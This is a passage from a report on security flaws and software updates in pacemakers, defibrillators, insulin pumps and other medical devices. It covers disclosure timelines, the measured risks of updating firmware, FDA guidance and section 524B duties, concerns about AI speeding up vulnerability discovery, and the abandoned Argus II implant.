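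As of mid-2026, the newest entry on the FDA list was a January 2025 notice about bedside patient monitors, and the last entry about a named implant was the radio-link notice of March 2019. That gap began four years before stricter US rules for connected devices took effect in March 2023, so the rules cannot explain why it began. The list is also incomplete. According to the Star Tribune, a Minnesota newspaper, all three major US pacemaker companies published security alerts about their programmers between 2016 and late 2018, but the FDA list has an entry only for Medtronic's. CISA also publishes its own advisories, so flaws may have been found that are not on the FDA list.

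### How long the remedies took

| Device | Made public | Remedy available | Delay | Kind of remedy | Number affected | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Jude home monitors | Aug 25, 2016 | Jan 9, 2017 | 137 days | Automatic software update | Not stated | None known |
| St. Jude/Abbott pacemakers | Aug 25, 2016 | Aug 29, 2017 | 369 days | Firmware update at a clinic | About 465,000 (US) | None known |
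| St. Jude/Abbott defibrillators | Aug 25, 2016 | Apr 17, 2018 | 600 days | Firmware update at a clinic; for the oldest models, only the option of disabling the radio | About 350,000 (US) | None known |
| Medtronic programmers | Feb 27, 2018 | Oct 11, 2018 (network closed); Jan 30, 2020 (reopened with fixes) | 226 days; 702 days | Withdrawal of the update channel, then a repaired one | About 34,000 | None known |
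| Medtronic defibrillators (radio link) | Mar 21, 2019 | Jan 30, 2020 (first models); Jun 3, 2021 (last release) | 315 days; 805 days | Interim advice, then staged updates at a clinic | Hundreds of thousands of units | None known |
| Medtronic older insulin pumps | Jun 27, 2019 | Jun 27, 2019 | 0 days | Replacement of the pump | About 4,000 patients (US) | None known |

The delays varied roughly with where the software ran. A home monitor can update itself over a phone line or the internet, and St. Jude's monitor did so first. Fixes for implants took between 10 months and more than two years. Implant firmware needs FDA approval before release, but the companies did not publish their application dates, so it is impossible to tell how much of the wait was engineering and how much was review. After approval, Abbott took six days to release its pacemaker update and six days to announce its defibrillator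 update.

The count of zero days for the insulin pumps is misleading because it starts when the public learned of the flaw, and the FDA and Medtronic announced the flaw and the remedy together. They must have known about the flaw earlier, but the notice does not say when. For the St. Jude defibrillators, the count would be just over four years instead of 600 days if it started at the private assessment of April 2014. The FDA did not say that the flaws of 2014 and 2016 were all the same, so four years is an upper estimate of how long the company had known about any one of them.

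The count of days also ends on the date a remedy became available, and many patients would have received it months later, at their next routine visit. The figures are still useful for judging plans for adaptive implants. A company may be able to retrain a model in a week, but the quickest change to implant firmware in this group took 315 days from the public notice, even though the maker had strong reasons to fix the flaw.

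### The argument over disclosure

Most security researchers practice coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the maker or a government agency, and all parties wait to publish until a fix, or at least useful advice, is ready. MedSec and Muddy Waters went straight to the public and stood to profit from doing so.

The best argument for the short-sellers' decision to publish the flaws is that St. Jude might not have acted on another private report. A firm it hired had privately assessed its security in 2014, and St. Jude had marked the risks as acceptable. Patients and doctors also had reason to want to know about the flaws while choosing which device to implant. Security research costs money, and short-selling is one way to pay for it. The government later confirmed flaws in the devices, and St. Jude released the first fix within five months of the public report.

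But publication also alerted potential attackers to the devices' weaknesses when patients could do nothing about them, a period that lasted 369 days for the pacemakers and 600 for the defibrillators. A short-seller earns more if the news is frightening and no fix is available, which gives it a motive to exaggerate and to publish early. Readers of the August 2016 report could not easily tell how much of it reflected the evidence and how much reflected Muddy Waters' financial interest. St. Jude also had a conflict of interest, with a $25 billion sale pending, so its denial was not much more reliable. The case was settled, so no court ruled on whether Muddy Waters had exaggerated.

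Medtronic's cases show that coordinated disclosure can also be slow. The Star Tribune reported that Medtronic acknowledged its first responses to Rios and Butts had been too slow. The two researchers demonstrated the programmer flaws at a security conference in August 2018, and Medtronic closed the network two months later. In its letter to hospitals, Medtronic (2018) attributed its change of position to further review with the FDA and outside researchers. The conference demonstration may have sped up the closure, but the dates alone can't prove it.

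In the radio-link case, no patient could get a fix until 315 days after the flaw became public, a wait not much shorter than the one for St. Jude's pacemakers. The main difference was that the FDA had advice for patients on the first day, whereas it took 137 days to issue its first safety notice after the Muddy Waters report. The 2014 assessment suggests that St. Jude needed outside pressure, but MedSec could have applied some by going to the FDA, which can inspect factories and hold up approvals. Nothing in the record shows that anyone had to trade on the findings to get the flaws fixed.

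News of a flaw can alarm patients however it comes out. A frightened patient might unplug the home monitor and miss a warning about a failing lead, or ask for surgery to replace a working device. Abbott's 2018 letter concerned a battery defect known to have harmed people. Doctors had reported complications from replacement surgery more often than harm from the faulty batteries, so Abbott advised against replacing devices that showed no sign of the defect. The case for surgery is even weaker for a security flaw that is not known to have harmed anyone.

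Withholding news of a flaw can also harm patients, who can't take precautions against a risk they haven't heard of. The FDA believes it should tell the public promptly, in clear language that explicitly discusses the risks, according to HealthITSecurity, a trade news site. The notices do not include counts of patients who unplugged a monitor or asked for an operation, so they can't be used to measure how much alarm the news caused.

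### What "no known harm" can and cannot show

The FDA says it is not aware of any injury or death from a security incident involving the devices on its list, or of anyone deliberately targeting one in clinical use. Every notice about these devices includes a similar statement. The absence of reports is evidence that attackers have not harmed heart patients in large numbers, because doctors would probably have noticed a cluster of strange failures. It also supports the advice to leave the implants in place, since removing them requires surgery, which has known complications.

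The lack of reported attacks is much weaker evidence that no attack has ever happened. Security researchers told the Star Tribune that a secret attack would be hard to verify. Someone has to suspect foul play before they can report it, and a dead battery or a missed heartbeat has many innocent explanations.

St. Jude's handling of a battery defect in its defibrillators shows how easily a company can miss the cause of a failure. Lithium deposits could short-circuit the battery and drain it, in some cases within a day. The FDA reviewed 42 of the company's analyses of returned devices from 2011 to 2014. The battery supplier had found evidence of lithium deposits, but St. Jude repeatedly wrote that the cause "could not be determined." It then omitted these cases from its estimate of how common the defect was, and kept distributing the batteries until October 2016. Press reports linked the defect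 to two deaths. A company that records a physical fault as unexplained despite its supplier's evidence could easily do the same with a battery that an intruder had drained.

Suppose that nobody reports an attack on any of 465,000 pacemakers for a year. If every attack is detected and reported, a standard statistical rule for zero events implies that the expected number is unlikely to be above three a year. If only one in ten is, the limit rises to about 30. These rough limits also treat attacks as random accidents. Battery failures occur at a fairly steady rate, so one year's count helps predict the next. A year without attacks is a less reliable guide because an attacker can decide to start at any time.

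Tampering would be harder to detect in devices that learn. If investigators suspect tampering with a locked model, they can in principle compare the software in the device with the version the maker released. An implant that retrains itself overnight would no longer match the released version even if nobody had tampered with it, and a change in its behaviour may be what the designers intended. Investigators could tell learning from tampering only if the maker had a protected record of every change the device made to itself and the data behind each change.

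## How risky is it to update a device inside a patient?

When Abbott released its pacemaker update in August 2017, nobody was known to have exploited the security flaws it fixed. Installing it meant rewriting the program of a working pacemaker, and CISA relayed Abbott's advice to approach such updates with caution because they can make a device malfunction. Abbott published failure rates before the release and observed rates afterwards, so this update is a useful starting point for estimating the risk.

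### What happens during the visit

Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), a letter to doctors, describes how clinics update a pacemaker. An Abbott representative first loads new software onto the clinic's programmer. When staff next use the programmer to read an affected pacemaker, they see an alert that an update is available. They print the patient's settings in case the pacemaker loses them, start the download, and hold a wand connected to the programmer over the implant for the three minutes or so that the download takes.

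During those three minutes the pacemaker runs in a backup mode, VVI pacing at 67 beats a minute, which senses and paces only one of the heart's lower chambers. This is enough to keep a patient alive, but the pacemaker stops coordinating the upper and lower chambers, which makes some people feel unwell. CSANZ's *Software upgrade info* (2017), a notice for clinics in Australia and New Zealand, gave special instructions for patients who get symptoms because their hearts also conduct signals backwards, from the lower chambers to the upper ones. Clinics were to keep these patients lying down and watch them throughout the update.

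After the update, staff check that the pacemaker has left backup mode and recovered its settings. Some patients are "pacing-dependent", meaning their hearts beat far too slowly, or not at all, without the device. Abbott suggested updating these patients' pacemakers where staff could provide temporary pacing and replace the pacemaker if necessary.

Updating a defibrillator is similar, but Abbott's *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates* (2018) describes two extra hazards. Pacing pauses for one to three seconds at the start, and the device can't detect or shock a dangerous rhythm until the update is over, so the clinic needs an external defibrillator at hand. This gap in protection is itself a small risk. If a patient has a 5% chance of needing a shock in a given year, the chance in any particular three minutes is about one in 3.5 million. A defibrillator that stayed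 in backup mode after the patient went home would be far more dangerous, which is why Abbott told staff to confirm that shock therapy was on again.

### Predicted and observed failure rates

Abbott reported in its 2017 letter that during its earlier firmware updates, 0.161% of devices reloaded their previous firmware because the update was incomplete, 0.023% lost their settings, and 0.003% stopped working completely. The FDA's notice, which CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces, gave the same rates.

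These failures differ greatly in severity. A pacemaker that reloads its old firmware is about as safe as it was before the update, but it still has the old security flaws. If settings are lost, staff can re-enter them from the printout. A complete loss of function could kill a patient who depends on pacing if nobody in the room can pace the heart another way.

The 0.003% rate for complete loss is also the least certain. Abbott did not say how many updates any of its percentages were based on, but one failure in 33,000 updates would give this rate, so it may come from a single device. If so, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

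By April 2018 Abbott had results from the pacemaker update itself. About 0.62% of devices had an incomplete update and stayed in backup mode, nearly four times the 0.161% the company had given. In every case, Abbott's technical staff helped the clinic complete the update or restore the old firmware. Another 0.14% of patients complained of discomfort, or of the pacing pulse stimulating the diaphragm or the tissue around the implant, while the device was in backup mode. Abbott had no reports of serious adverse events.

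These results are reassuring about harm, but they depended on updating the pacemakers in a clinic, where someone noticed that the device was stuck and called for help before the patient left. If implants updated themselves at home overnight and failed at the same rate, six patients in every thousand would wake up on backup pacing and might not know it.

The results are harder to interpret for complete failure. If clinics had updated 116,000 pacemakers by then, at the 2017 rate we would expect three or four complete losses, with only about a 3% chance of seeing none, so seeing none would suggest that the true rate was lower. If they had updated 20,000, the chance of seeing none would be better than even, and the result would be very weak evidence about the true rate.

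### How many patients had the update

A few months after the release, Abbott declined to say how many patients had received the update, according to Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*. *Factors Influencing the Decision to Proceed to Firmware Upgrades to Implanted Pacemakers* (Saxon and colleagues, 2018) later examined how the decision to update was made, and *Rates of Adoption and Outcomes after Firmware Updates* (Saxon and Varma, 2020) covered adoption and outcomes. The clearest figure for early uptake comes from an opinion article, *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, which cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. If the same proportion held for all 465,000 US pacemakers, about 349,000 would still have had the flaws after that visit.

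The low uptake may reflect good reasons to decline the update rather than neglect. Abbott asked doctors to consider whether the patient was pacing-dependent, how old the device was and what the patient wanted. A pacing-dependent patient has the most to lose from a failed update. An old pacemaker will soon need replacing anyway, and every affected model made from August 28, 2017 came with the new firmware installed.

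Doctors also had an estimate of the update's risk, roughly a 3 in 100,000 chance of disabling the pacemaker, but nobody could estimate the chance of an attack. A patient who thought an attack was less likely than that had a reasonable case for declining the update.

Keeping old firmware carries risks even without an attacker. In a case report, Qian, Channels and colleagues describe how St. Jude and Abbott defibrillators with outdated firmware can reset into a basic hardware mode when too many events queue up for processing. This reset, which updated firmware can prevent, makes inappropriate treatment more likely. Makers often put several fixes in one release, so a patient who declines a security update may also miss a fix like this.

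### When software is the cure, the cause or both

Security is only one reason for changing a device's software. *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 distinct safety notices issued in 20 countries from 2014 to 2024, 50 of which were updates to earlier notices. The researchers found 52 underlying problems in those 50 updates, of which 16 were electrical and 16 involved software.

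Updates can improve how a device treats patients. Defibrillators implanted just under the skin can mistake the heart's electrical recovery after a beat for another beat, count one beat as two, and deliver an unnecessary shock. Larbig, Motloch and colleagues (2018), in *Device updates successfully reduce T‑wave oversensing and inappropriate shocks*, followed 139 patients at one German hospital and found fewer of these errors with newer devices and software. The study used existing records and did not randomise patients, so other changes in care may explain part of the improvement.

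Software can also limit the effects of a hardware fault. In some Abbott defibrillators, a faulty Bluetooth component could drain the battery. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Abbott Bluetooth Component Issues with Certain ICDs and CRT Ds*, new firmware slows the drain enough to leave time, typically years, to plan a replacement. The estimated risk of harm from the fault was 0.06% in one group of devices and 0.0007% in another. If the new firmware had the same 0.003% chance of disabling a device as Abbott's earlier updates, it would clearly be worthwhile for the first group but might be more dangerous than the fault for the second. This comparison is rough because the 0.003% figure comes from different devices and a defibrillator disabled in a clinic may not harm the patient.

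Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE pacemakers show how a software fix can introduce new faults. The original problem was in the battery, and the FDA recall record lists the cause as a nonconforming material or component. In some of these pacemakers, the battery's internal resistance rises, so its voltage can drop too low when the device uses extra power for radio communication. The pacemaker then resets. Three resets within 48 hours put the pacemaker into Safety Mode, a backup mode it can't leave, so surgeons have to replace the device, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*.

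According to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, Boston Scientific released an update called SMR5 in August 2025 that tests the battery and switches off the long-range radio link if the battery's resistance gets too high. In September the company warned customers that SMR5 did not always shut the link off completely, and that a magnet near the pacemaker could make it misread the battery test and shut off the link unnecessarily. A further update, SMR6, became available on March 19, 2026, and fixes both problems and a third that company engineers had found before it affected any patient.

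The battery test in SMR6 may be too sensitive, so surgeons could replace some pacemakers earlier than necessary. Boston Scientific is developing another update to improve the test. On May 7, 2026 the FDA added a note to its older safety communication directing readers to the March recall for current advice.

As of March 18, 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the issue. These totals cover the whole battery problem, so it isn't possible to tell from them how much harm, if any, SMR5 caused. Many of the injuries may be early replacements, because US reporting rules count an injury as serious if it needs surgery to prevent permanent damage. The March advice suggests that even the flawed update was better than none. Patients at risk who had never received SMR5 were to come in promptly if their pacemaker had four years or less of battery life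 left, while those who already had it could wait for a routine visit.

A software error can stop the Impella heart pump, and a fix was still in development when the FDA last updated its notice, on June 22, 2026. The Impella is a small pump on a catheter that supports a failing heart in hospital, with a controller outside the body. The FDA's *Heart Pump Controller Correction* describes an error that can make the controller restart when the patient's heart has produced almost no pulse for more than 80 minutes and the pressure in its lower left chamber then changes suddenly. The screen goes black and the pump stops, and it can take up to 75 seconds to return to its previous level of support. By April 27, Abiomed, the maker, had reported two serious injuries and one death.

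A spare controller protects against a broken part but not against this error, because it runs the same software and will restart in the same conditions. The error comes from a calculation that estimates the pressure in the heart, and hiding the result on the display doesn't prevent it because the calculation continues. A function that only informs the doctor can therefore stop the treatment if it isn't properly separated from the treatment. In a recall that began in February 2026, the FDA attributed another Impella controller problem, a delayed alarm for a blocked fluid line, to software design.

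On February 12, 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of the iPhone app that works with its t:slim X2 insulin pump. The app could crash repeatedly, with the phone restarting it each time. According to an FDA bulletin, this cycle caused so much Bluetooth traffic that the pump's battery could run down and the pump could shut off, stopping the patient's insulin. The pump's dosing algorithm was working as designed. Tandem fixed the problem through the app after several attempts.

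Tandem began a recall in March and offered version 2.7.1 of its mobile app, but it told users in an August 9 letter, *Mobile App Version 2.7 Crashing Resulting in Pump Battery Depletion* (2024), that batteries might still be draining. It released version 2.8.2 on August 20. In October it asked customers to delete the app and reinstall 2.8.2, according to the FDA recall record, which lists a software design change as the cause. This last instruction came about eight months after the faulty release, even though a phone app is one of the easiest parts of the system to replace.

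Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* reports that 224 injuries from the app had been reported by April 15 and that the recall covered 85,863 devices. Tandem later counted 107 confirmed adverse events, with two hospitalisations and no deaths, according to 24x7 Magazine, a trade outlet. This count is lower, probably because it includes only confirmed events.

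### What repeated updates would add up to

A maker that retrained a model regularly might want to update implants far more often than Abbott did. If every update has the same chance *p* of failing, the chance that *n* updates all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a patient's chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for ten years of yearly updates (*n* = 10) and monthly updates (*n* = 120).

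| Failure | Chance per update | Expected number in one update of 465,000 devices | Chance for one patient, yearly updates for ten years | Chance for one patient, monthly updates for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | 749 | 1.6% | 17.6% |
| Settings lost | 0.023% | 107 | 0.23% | 2.7% |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 | 0.03% | 0.36% |
| Any of these three | 0.187% | 870 | 1.9% | 20.1% |
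| Stuck in backup mode (observed by April 2018) | 0.62% | 2,883 | 6.0% | 52.6% |

The fourth row assumes that no device has two kinds of failure in the same update.

With yearly updates, the risk of complete loss of device function over ten years is about 1 in 3,300. With monthly updates it is about 1 in 280, or roughly 1,670 people among 465,000. An improvement to a rhythm detector might justify the risk of yearly updates, but it would have to be very large to justify monthly ones. If pacemakers got stuck in backup mode at the rate Abbott observed, this would happen at some point to more than half of patients on monthly updates.

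The formula assumes that one patient's updates are independent, meaning that a failure this month does not change the chance of a failure next month. This is probably untrue, because some devices may have an ageing battery or a weak radio signal that makes every update riskier. If one device in ten accounted for all the failures, the average rate per update would still be 0.187%, but the share of patients with at least one failure over 120 updates would fall from 20.1% to about 9%. Most patients would then be safer than the table suggests, while a minority would have repeated failures. Failure rates may also fall as engineers learn from early problems, or rise as devices age.

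Calculating the expected numbers for a single update doesn't require assuming that devices fail independently, but the results don't show whether many devices could fail together. An average of 14 complete losses per release could mean 14 scattered failures every time, or it could mean thousands of releases with no losses and one that disables every pacemaker that receives it, which hospitals could not cope with.

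These rates apply to rewriting an implant's firmware at a clinic. An update to a phone app or cloud service doesn't change the implant's own program, and if the installation fails, the user or the maker can usually install it again. But such an update can reach tens of thousands of people before anyone notices a problem, with no doctor or nurse present. It can do harm through the connection to the device, as Tandem's app did, or by misleading someone. *First reported case of a longevity overestimation error* describes a pacing-dependent 82-year-old woman who came to have her pacemaker replaced. A new tablet-based programmer showed four years of battery life remaining, while an older programmer showed one month. The implant had not changed, but a clinic that trusted the tablet might have sent her home without replacing it.

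A device that retrained itself every night might never rewrite its firmware, because it could store new numbers for the model and leave the rest of the program unchanged. That should be much safer than a firmware update, and it would need to be, because even a 0.003% chance of disabling the device each night would add up to a risk of about 10% over ten years.

### Staged release, rollback and fallback

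In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small group first, looks for problems, and then extends it to everyone else. Clinic updates are already partly staged because patients have appointments at different times. Abbott updated its pacemakers before its defibrillators, so it could give doctors the results of the first update when it announced the second.

The size of the first group determines which faults it can reveal. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of devices, a maker needs to update about 3/*p* of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For the 0.62% that stuck in backup mode, about 480 devices are enough. For a complete loss at 0.003%, the maker would need about 100,000, more than a fifth of all the pacemakers in the 2017 update, and would expect only about three cases. A staged release is therefore good at catching common failures that happen soon after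 installation. It would be unlikely to catch a fault like the Impella's, which appears only in very sick patients after more than an hour of unusual conditions.

Rollback means returning a device to its previous firmware version. Some of Abbott's pacemakers did this automatically when an update was incomplete, and technical staff did it for others. Rollback requires a working copy of the old firmware, in the device or the programmer, and an implant that can still communicate. It may fail if the new version has changed stored data into a form the old version can't read. After a complete loss of function, rollback may be impossible, and the patient then needs a new device.

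Even when rollback is possible, the old version may be worse. Rolling back a security update restores the flaw it fixed. An ACCOLADE pacemaker returned to the firmware it had before SMR5 would again be at risk of entering Safety Mode during daily life, so Boston Scientific had to correct the update with another one. For the Impella, the FDA notice covers all automated controllers and does not list an earlier software version as a remedy. Rollback also cannot undo a shock or a dose of insulin that the new version has already delivered.

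A fallback mode is a simpler way of working that a device uses when its main program can't run. Its value depends on what the patient needs from the device and whether the device can return to normal operation. Abbott's VVI mode keeps a pacemaker patient alive during an update and normally ends by itself, but a defibrillator in backup mode can't deliver the shock it was implanted for. ACCOLADE's Safety Mode provides basic pacing, but the device can't leave it, so a temporary voltage problem can lead to surgery. If an insulin pump shuts off, the patient has to notice and switch to injections, and a sleeping patient depends on the alarm to wake them.

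## What must manufacturers now do about vulnerabilities, and for how long?

In December 2016, the FDA published its main guidance on security flaws in devices already on sale. Six years later, Congress made part of that guidance law. The law requires makers of new connected devices to supply patches, but it doesn't set a deadline in days or a minimum number of years of support.

### The 2016 advice

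The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) asks a maker to judge how easily someone could exploit each vulnerability and how badly it could hurt a patient. Harm ranges from negligible (temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death). The maker then has to classify the risk as either "controlled", meaning acceptably low given the protections already in place, or "uncontrolled". Theft of medical records doesn't count as patient harm here, so a flaw that exposes data but can't affect treatment is usually a controlled risk.

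Nobody has good data on how likely an attack is. The FDA lets manufacturers use a worst-case estimate or assume that the attack will happen, but it prefers a system that scores the flaw on factors such as whether an attacker needs physical access. For a defibrillator, the possible harm is often death, so the decision mostly depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit.

If the risk is controlled, the fix is a routine update. The maker generally doesn't have to report it as a correction, and the FDA typically doesn't need to review it before release. For a device with premarket approval, the maker describes the change in its annual report.

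If the risk is uncontrolled, the maker should fix it as quickly as possible and must report it to the FDA under the federal rule on corrections and removals. The FDA does not intend to enforce that reporting rule, however, if the maker meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells users, identifies any interim protection and draws up a plan.
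- Within 60 days, it distributes a tested fix that makes the risk acceptable.
- It actively takes part in an organisation for sharing security warnings, such as the one now called Health-ISAC.

A manufacturer that misses the 60-day window loses only its exemption from reporting, although the window is often described as a deadline for patching. Separately, the FDA may treat a device with an unremedied, uncontrolled risk as violating the law.

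In one of the FDA's examples, an unauthorised person could reprogram a pacemaker or defibrillator, and the maker distributes a tested emergency patch within 60 days. The fastest implant firmware fix in the St. Jude and Medtronic cases took 315 days, so 60 days seems very optimistic, at least for implants whose new firmware needs FDA approval.

A manufacturer can also meet the 60-day condition with a "compensating control", a protection outside the device's own design, if the control makes the risk acceptable. For example, a hospital can disconnect a bedside machine from its network. *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026) covers this approach for hospitals. It is less useful for implants because patients take them home. Switching off the radio in Abbott's oldest defibrillators would also have ended home monitoring.

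### What Congress made compulsory

Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect on March 29, 2023. Since October 1 of that year, the checklist the FDA uses to turn away incomplete applications has also included cybersecurity information. *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) described this change in advance.

The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* applies to "cyber devices", which contain software the maker has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The Congressional Research Service expects many AI-enabled devices to qualify.

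The FDA counts a pacemaker that communicates only with a wand held over the chest as an internet device. It interprets "ability to connect" to include radio links, magnetic communication between an implant and its programmer, and even a USB port used only for servicing, whether or not the connection is intentional. This interpretation covers almost every programmable implant, but it appears in guidance, so a maker could challenge it in court.

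Anyone applying to sell a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. They must also maintain processes that keep the device and its related systems reasonably secure, and make patches available. Patches for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" must come on a regular cycle that the maker can justify. Patches for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks must come "as soon as possible", outside that cycle.

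The third is to give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the components in the device's software, including commercial and open-source ones. In December 2021 the FDA warned of a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and makers had to work out which of their devices contained it. An accurate bill of materials lets a maker find the affected devices in minutes, though it doesn't fix the flaw. Without one, the maker may not know that any of its devices are affected.

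### What the February 2026 guidance adds

The FDA's current guidance on these duties is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3. It adds little to the June 2025 version, which introduced the recommendations on section 524B. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reports that the 2026 version updates references from the old quality rules to the new ones. The FDA issued it through a procedure for minor changes and clarifications, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

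The guidance is still the best account of what FDA reviewers expect. The FDA asks makers to give and justify a timetable for developing and releasing patches. The right timetable depends on risk, so a surgical robot might need a shorter patch cycle than a thermometer that only reports a patient's temperature. The FDA also recommends that makers track three figures: the share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, the time from identifying a flaw to patching it, and the time from a patch's release to its installation in all devices in use. The third figure matters most for implants. Abbott declined to say how many patients had received its 2017 pacemaker update; under this guidance, the FDA would have asked for data on the rollout. But makers give these figures to the agency, so doctors and patients might never see them.

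| Question | What the law requires | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices? | Cyber devices in applications made since March 29, 2023 | All devices with software, including older ones |
| How fast must a fix come? | "As soon as possible" for critical flaws; a justified regular cycle for others | For uncontrolled risks, advice to users within 30 days and a fix within 60 |
| Who gets the list of components? | The FDA | Users too, in a form that computers can read |
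| Must the maker report a fix? | Yes, if it corrects a risk to health | The FDA won't enforce this if the maker meets the four conditions of 2016 |
| How long must support last? | No period stated | Tell users when support is expected to end, if known |

### Why AI is shortening the time available

In 2026 health organisations began to warn that AI would leave them less time to patch. Health-ISAC's May bulletin, *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), describes research with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics on an Anthropic model that can find software flaws by itself. It projected that such tools would spread worldwide by late 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*, the researchers also warned that attackers using AI could exploit a flaw far sooner after finding it.

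Geller (2026) reported that by November AI had found widespread flaws in connected devices faster and more cheaply than people could (*AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). Manufacturers can use the same tools to find flaws before anyone else does, but they then have more patches to write, test and deliver.

Hospitals have started preparing to patch vulnerabilities faster. Denise Anderson, Health-ISAC's chief executive, said in the group's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes* that security teams would have to patch faster and plan to take devices offline to do so. Jefferson Health, a hospital system in Philadelphia, was arranging same-day patching windows, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*. The US standards agency NIST asked for comments on changing its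 National Vulnerability Database in response to AI, according to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2026). The FDA's guidance names that database as one source a device maker might monitor.

The Center for Internet Security's *Mythos AI* gives a calmer forecast. It predicts that AI will find mostly familiar kinds of flaw, which organisations already know how to handle, but will find more of them and sooner. That seems right, and for most office computers it may mean only more frequent updates. It is a bigger problem for implants, because nobody can take a pacemaker offline for several hours.

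AI could also change how a maker classifies an old flaw. A company may have rated a risk as controlled because exploiting the flaw took rare expertise. If a widely available tool later supplies that expertise, the risk may become uncontrolled even though the device hasn't changed. A fix that could have waited for the next regular update would then be urgent. Makers should therefore review their old ratings as well as new reports.

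### Can makers patch faster?

Device makers have good reasons to resist a timetable designed for office software, because hurried updates can hurt people. Tandem's phone app drained insulin pump batteries, and Boston Scientific had to revise its own correction to a pacemaker. The 2016 guidance addresses this risk by asking makers to test every fix and by stating that a control should not introduce more risk than the original vulnerability. The risk is a reason to test quickly and well, but it doesn't excuse a maker that has left a report unread for months. The law also requires makers only to make patches available, so a doctor can still advise a patient who depends on pacing to wait.

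FDA review also takes time, though the agency says routine security patches usually don't need it. That helps with home monitors and phone apps, but not with implant firmware that needs approval. A manufacturer that blames the FDA for a delay would be more convincing if it published the date it applied.

Makers also point out that releasing a patch doesn't get it installed. The imaging company Siemens Healthineers put the average time to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment at 491 days, according to Hodson (2026), in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*. The company said that hospital security teams lack staff and that clinicians put off updates for fear of disrupting their work. It has a government contract to simulate hospitals and find the best times to patch. Implants have a similar problem, though the 491-day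 figure doesn't cover them. If patients get updates at a yearly clinic visit, with visits spread evenly through the year, and a fix takes 315 days to release, the average patient gets it after about 497 days. Cutting the release time to 30 days would still leave an average of about 212 days, because the wait for an appointment would be the same.

Calling every patient in early would shorten that wait, but it would take a lot of clinic time, and each extra firmware update carries risk. A sensible compromise is to patch the home monitor and programmer immediately, since section 524B also covers related systems, and to group less urgent firmware changes into a few well-tested releases. If an attacker could exploit a serious flaw without going through the monitor or programmer, calling patients in may be the only good option.

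### How long does the duty last?

A patient who received a defibrillator in 2022 will depend on it until 2032 if it lasts ten years. If the FDA approved that model in 2021, the duty to supply patches under Section 524B doesn't automatically cover it, because the section did not exist when the maker applied. The maker may bring the model under the section by filing a PMA supplement to change it, which the FDA counts as an application. A model that its maker has stopped changing stays outside the section, although it may be the one that most needs a patch.

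The FDA still has some power over such devices. A note to the section in the U.S. Code preserves the agency's existing authority over cybersecurity, including for devices it approved or cleared before December 29, 2022. The 2016 advice also covers older devices, and an unfixed flaw can still lead to a recall or enforcement. But the newer law's explicit requirement that manufacturers provide patches does not cover these implants.

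Even a new implant can remain in use after a supplier stops supporting one of its components, for example if support for its radio software ends in year four. The FDA asks manufacturers for the end-of-support date of each component and a plan to update or replace components from outside suppliers if support ends. It suggests that a manufacturer's purchase contract could include a right to the source code if the supplier ends support too early, and it also mentions source code escrow, in which an independent party holds a copy of the code. These precautions are useful as long as the device has enough memory and battery life for the replacement. Software can't fix every flaw, however. In 2021, Fresenius Kabi found that about 1,200 of its hospital infusion pumps needed hardware changes to fix security flaws, according to the FDA.

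The FDA recommends that, when support for the whole device ends, the maker follow a previously announced process for transferring the risk and warning users that it will probably grow. A hospital can budget for a new machine, but a patient with an implanted defibrillator must choose between surgery and living with the risk. Support for an implant should arguably last as long as a typical patient will have it, but neither the law nor the guidance requires this.

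### When the maker leaves: the Second Sight implant

Second Sight, a small company in California, made the Argus II, an implant that restored a crude form of vision to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. A camera in the patient's glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which sent signals to electrodes on the retina. The FDA authorised it in 2013 through the humanitarian device exemption, a route for devices that treat rare conditions. The Argus II clearly shows what happens to patients when a maker abandons an implant, though it isn't a life-critical device.

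The company announced in 2019 that it would stop making the Argus II to concentrate on a brain implant, and in March 2020 it laid off most of its staff. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), an investigation by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes what followed. More than 350 people had the company's implants. Terry Byland, who had one in each eye, learned second-hand that the company had abandoned the technology. His implants still worked, but he could not get them repaired. Ross Doerr received his in 2019 and was expecting software upgrades that might improve his vision. He learned that they were cancelled when he called his therapist at the company, who had just been laid off.

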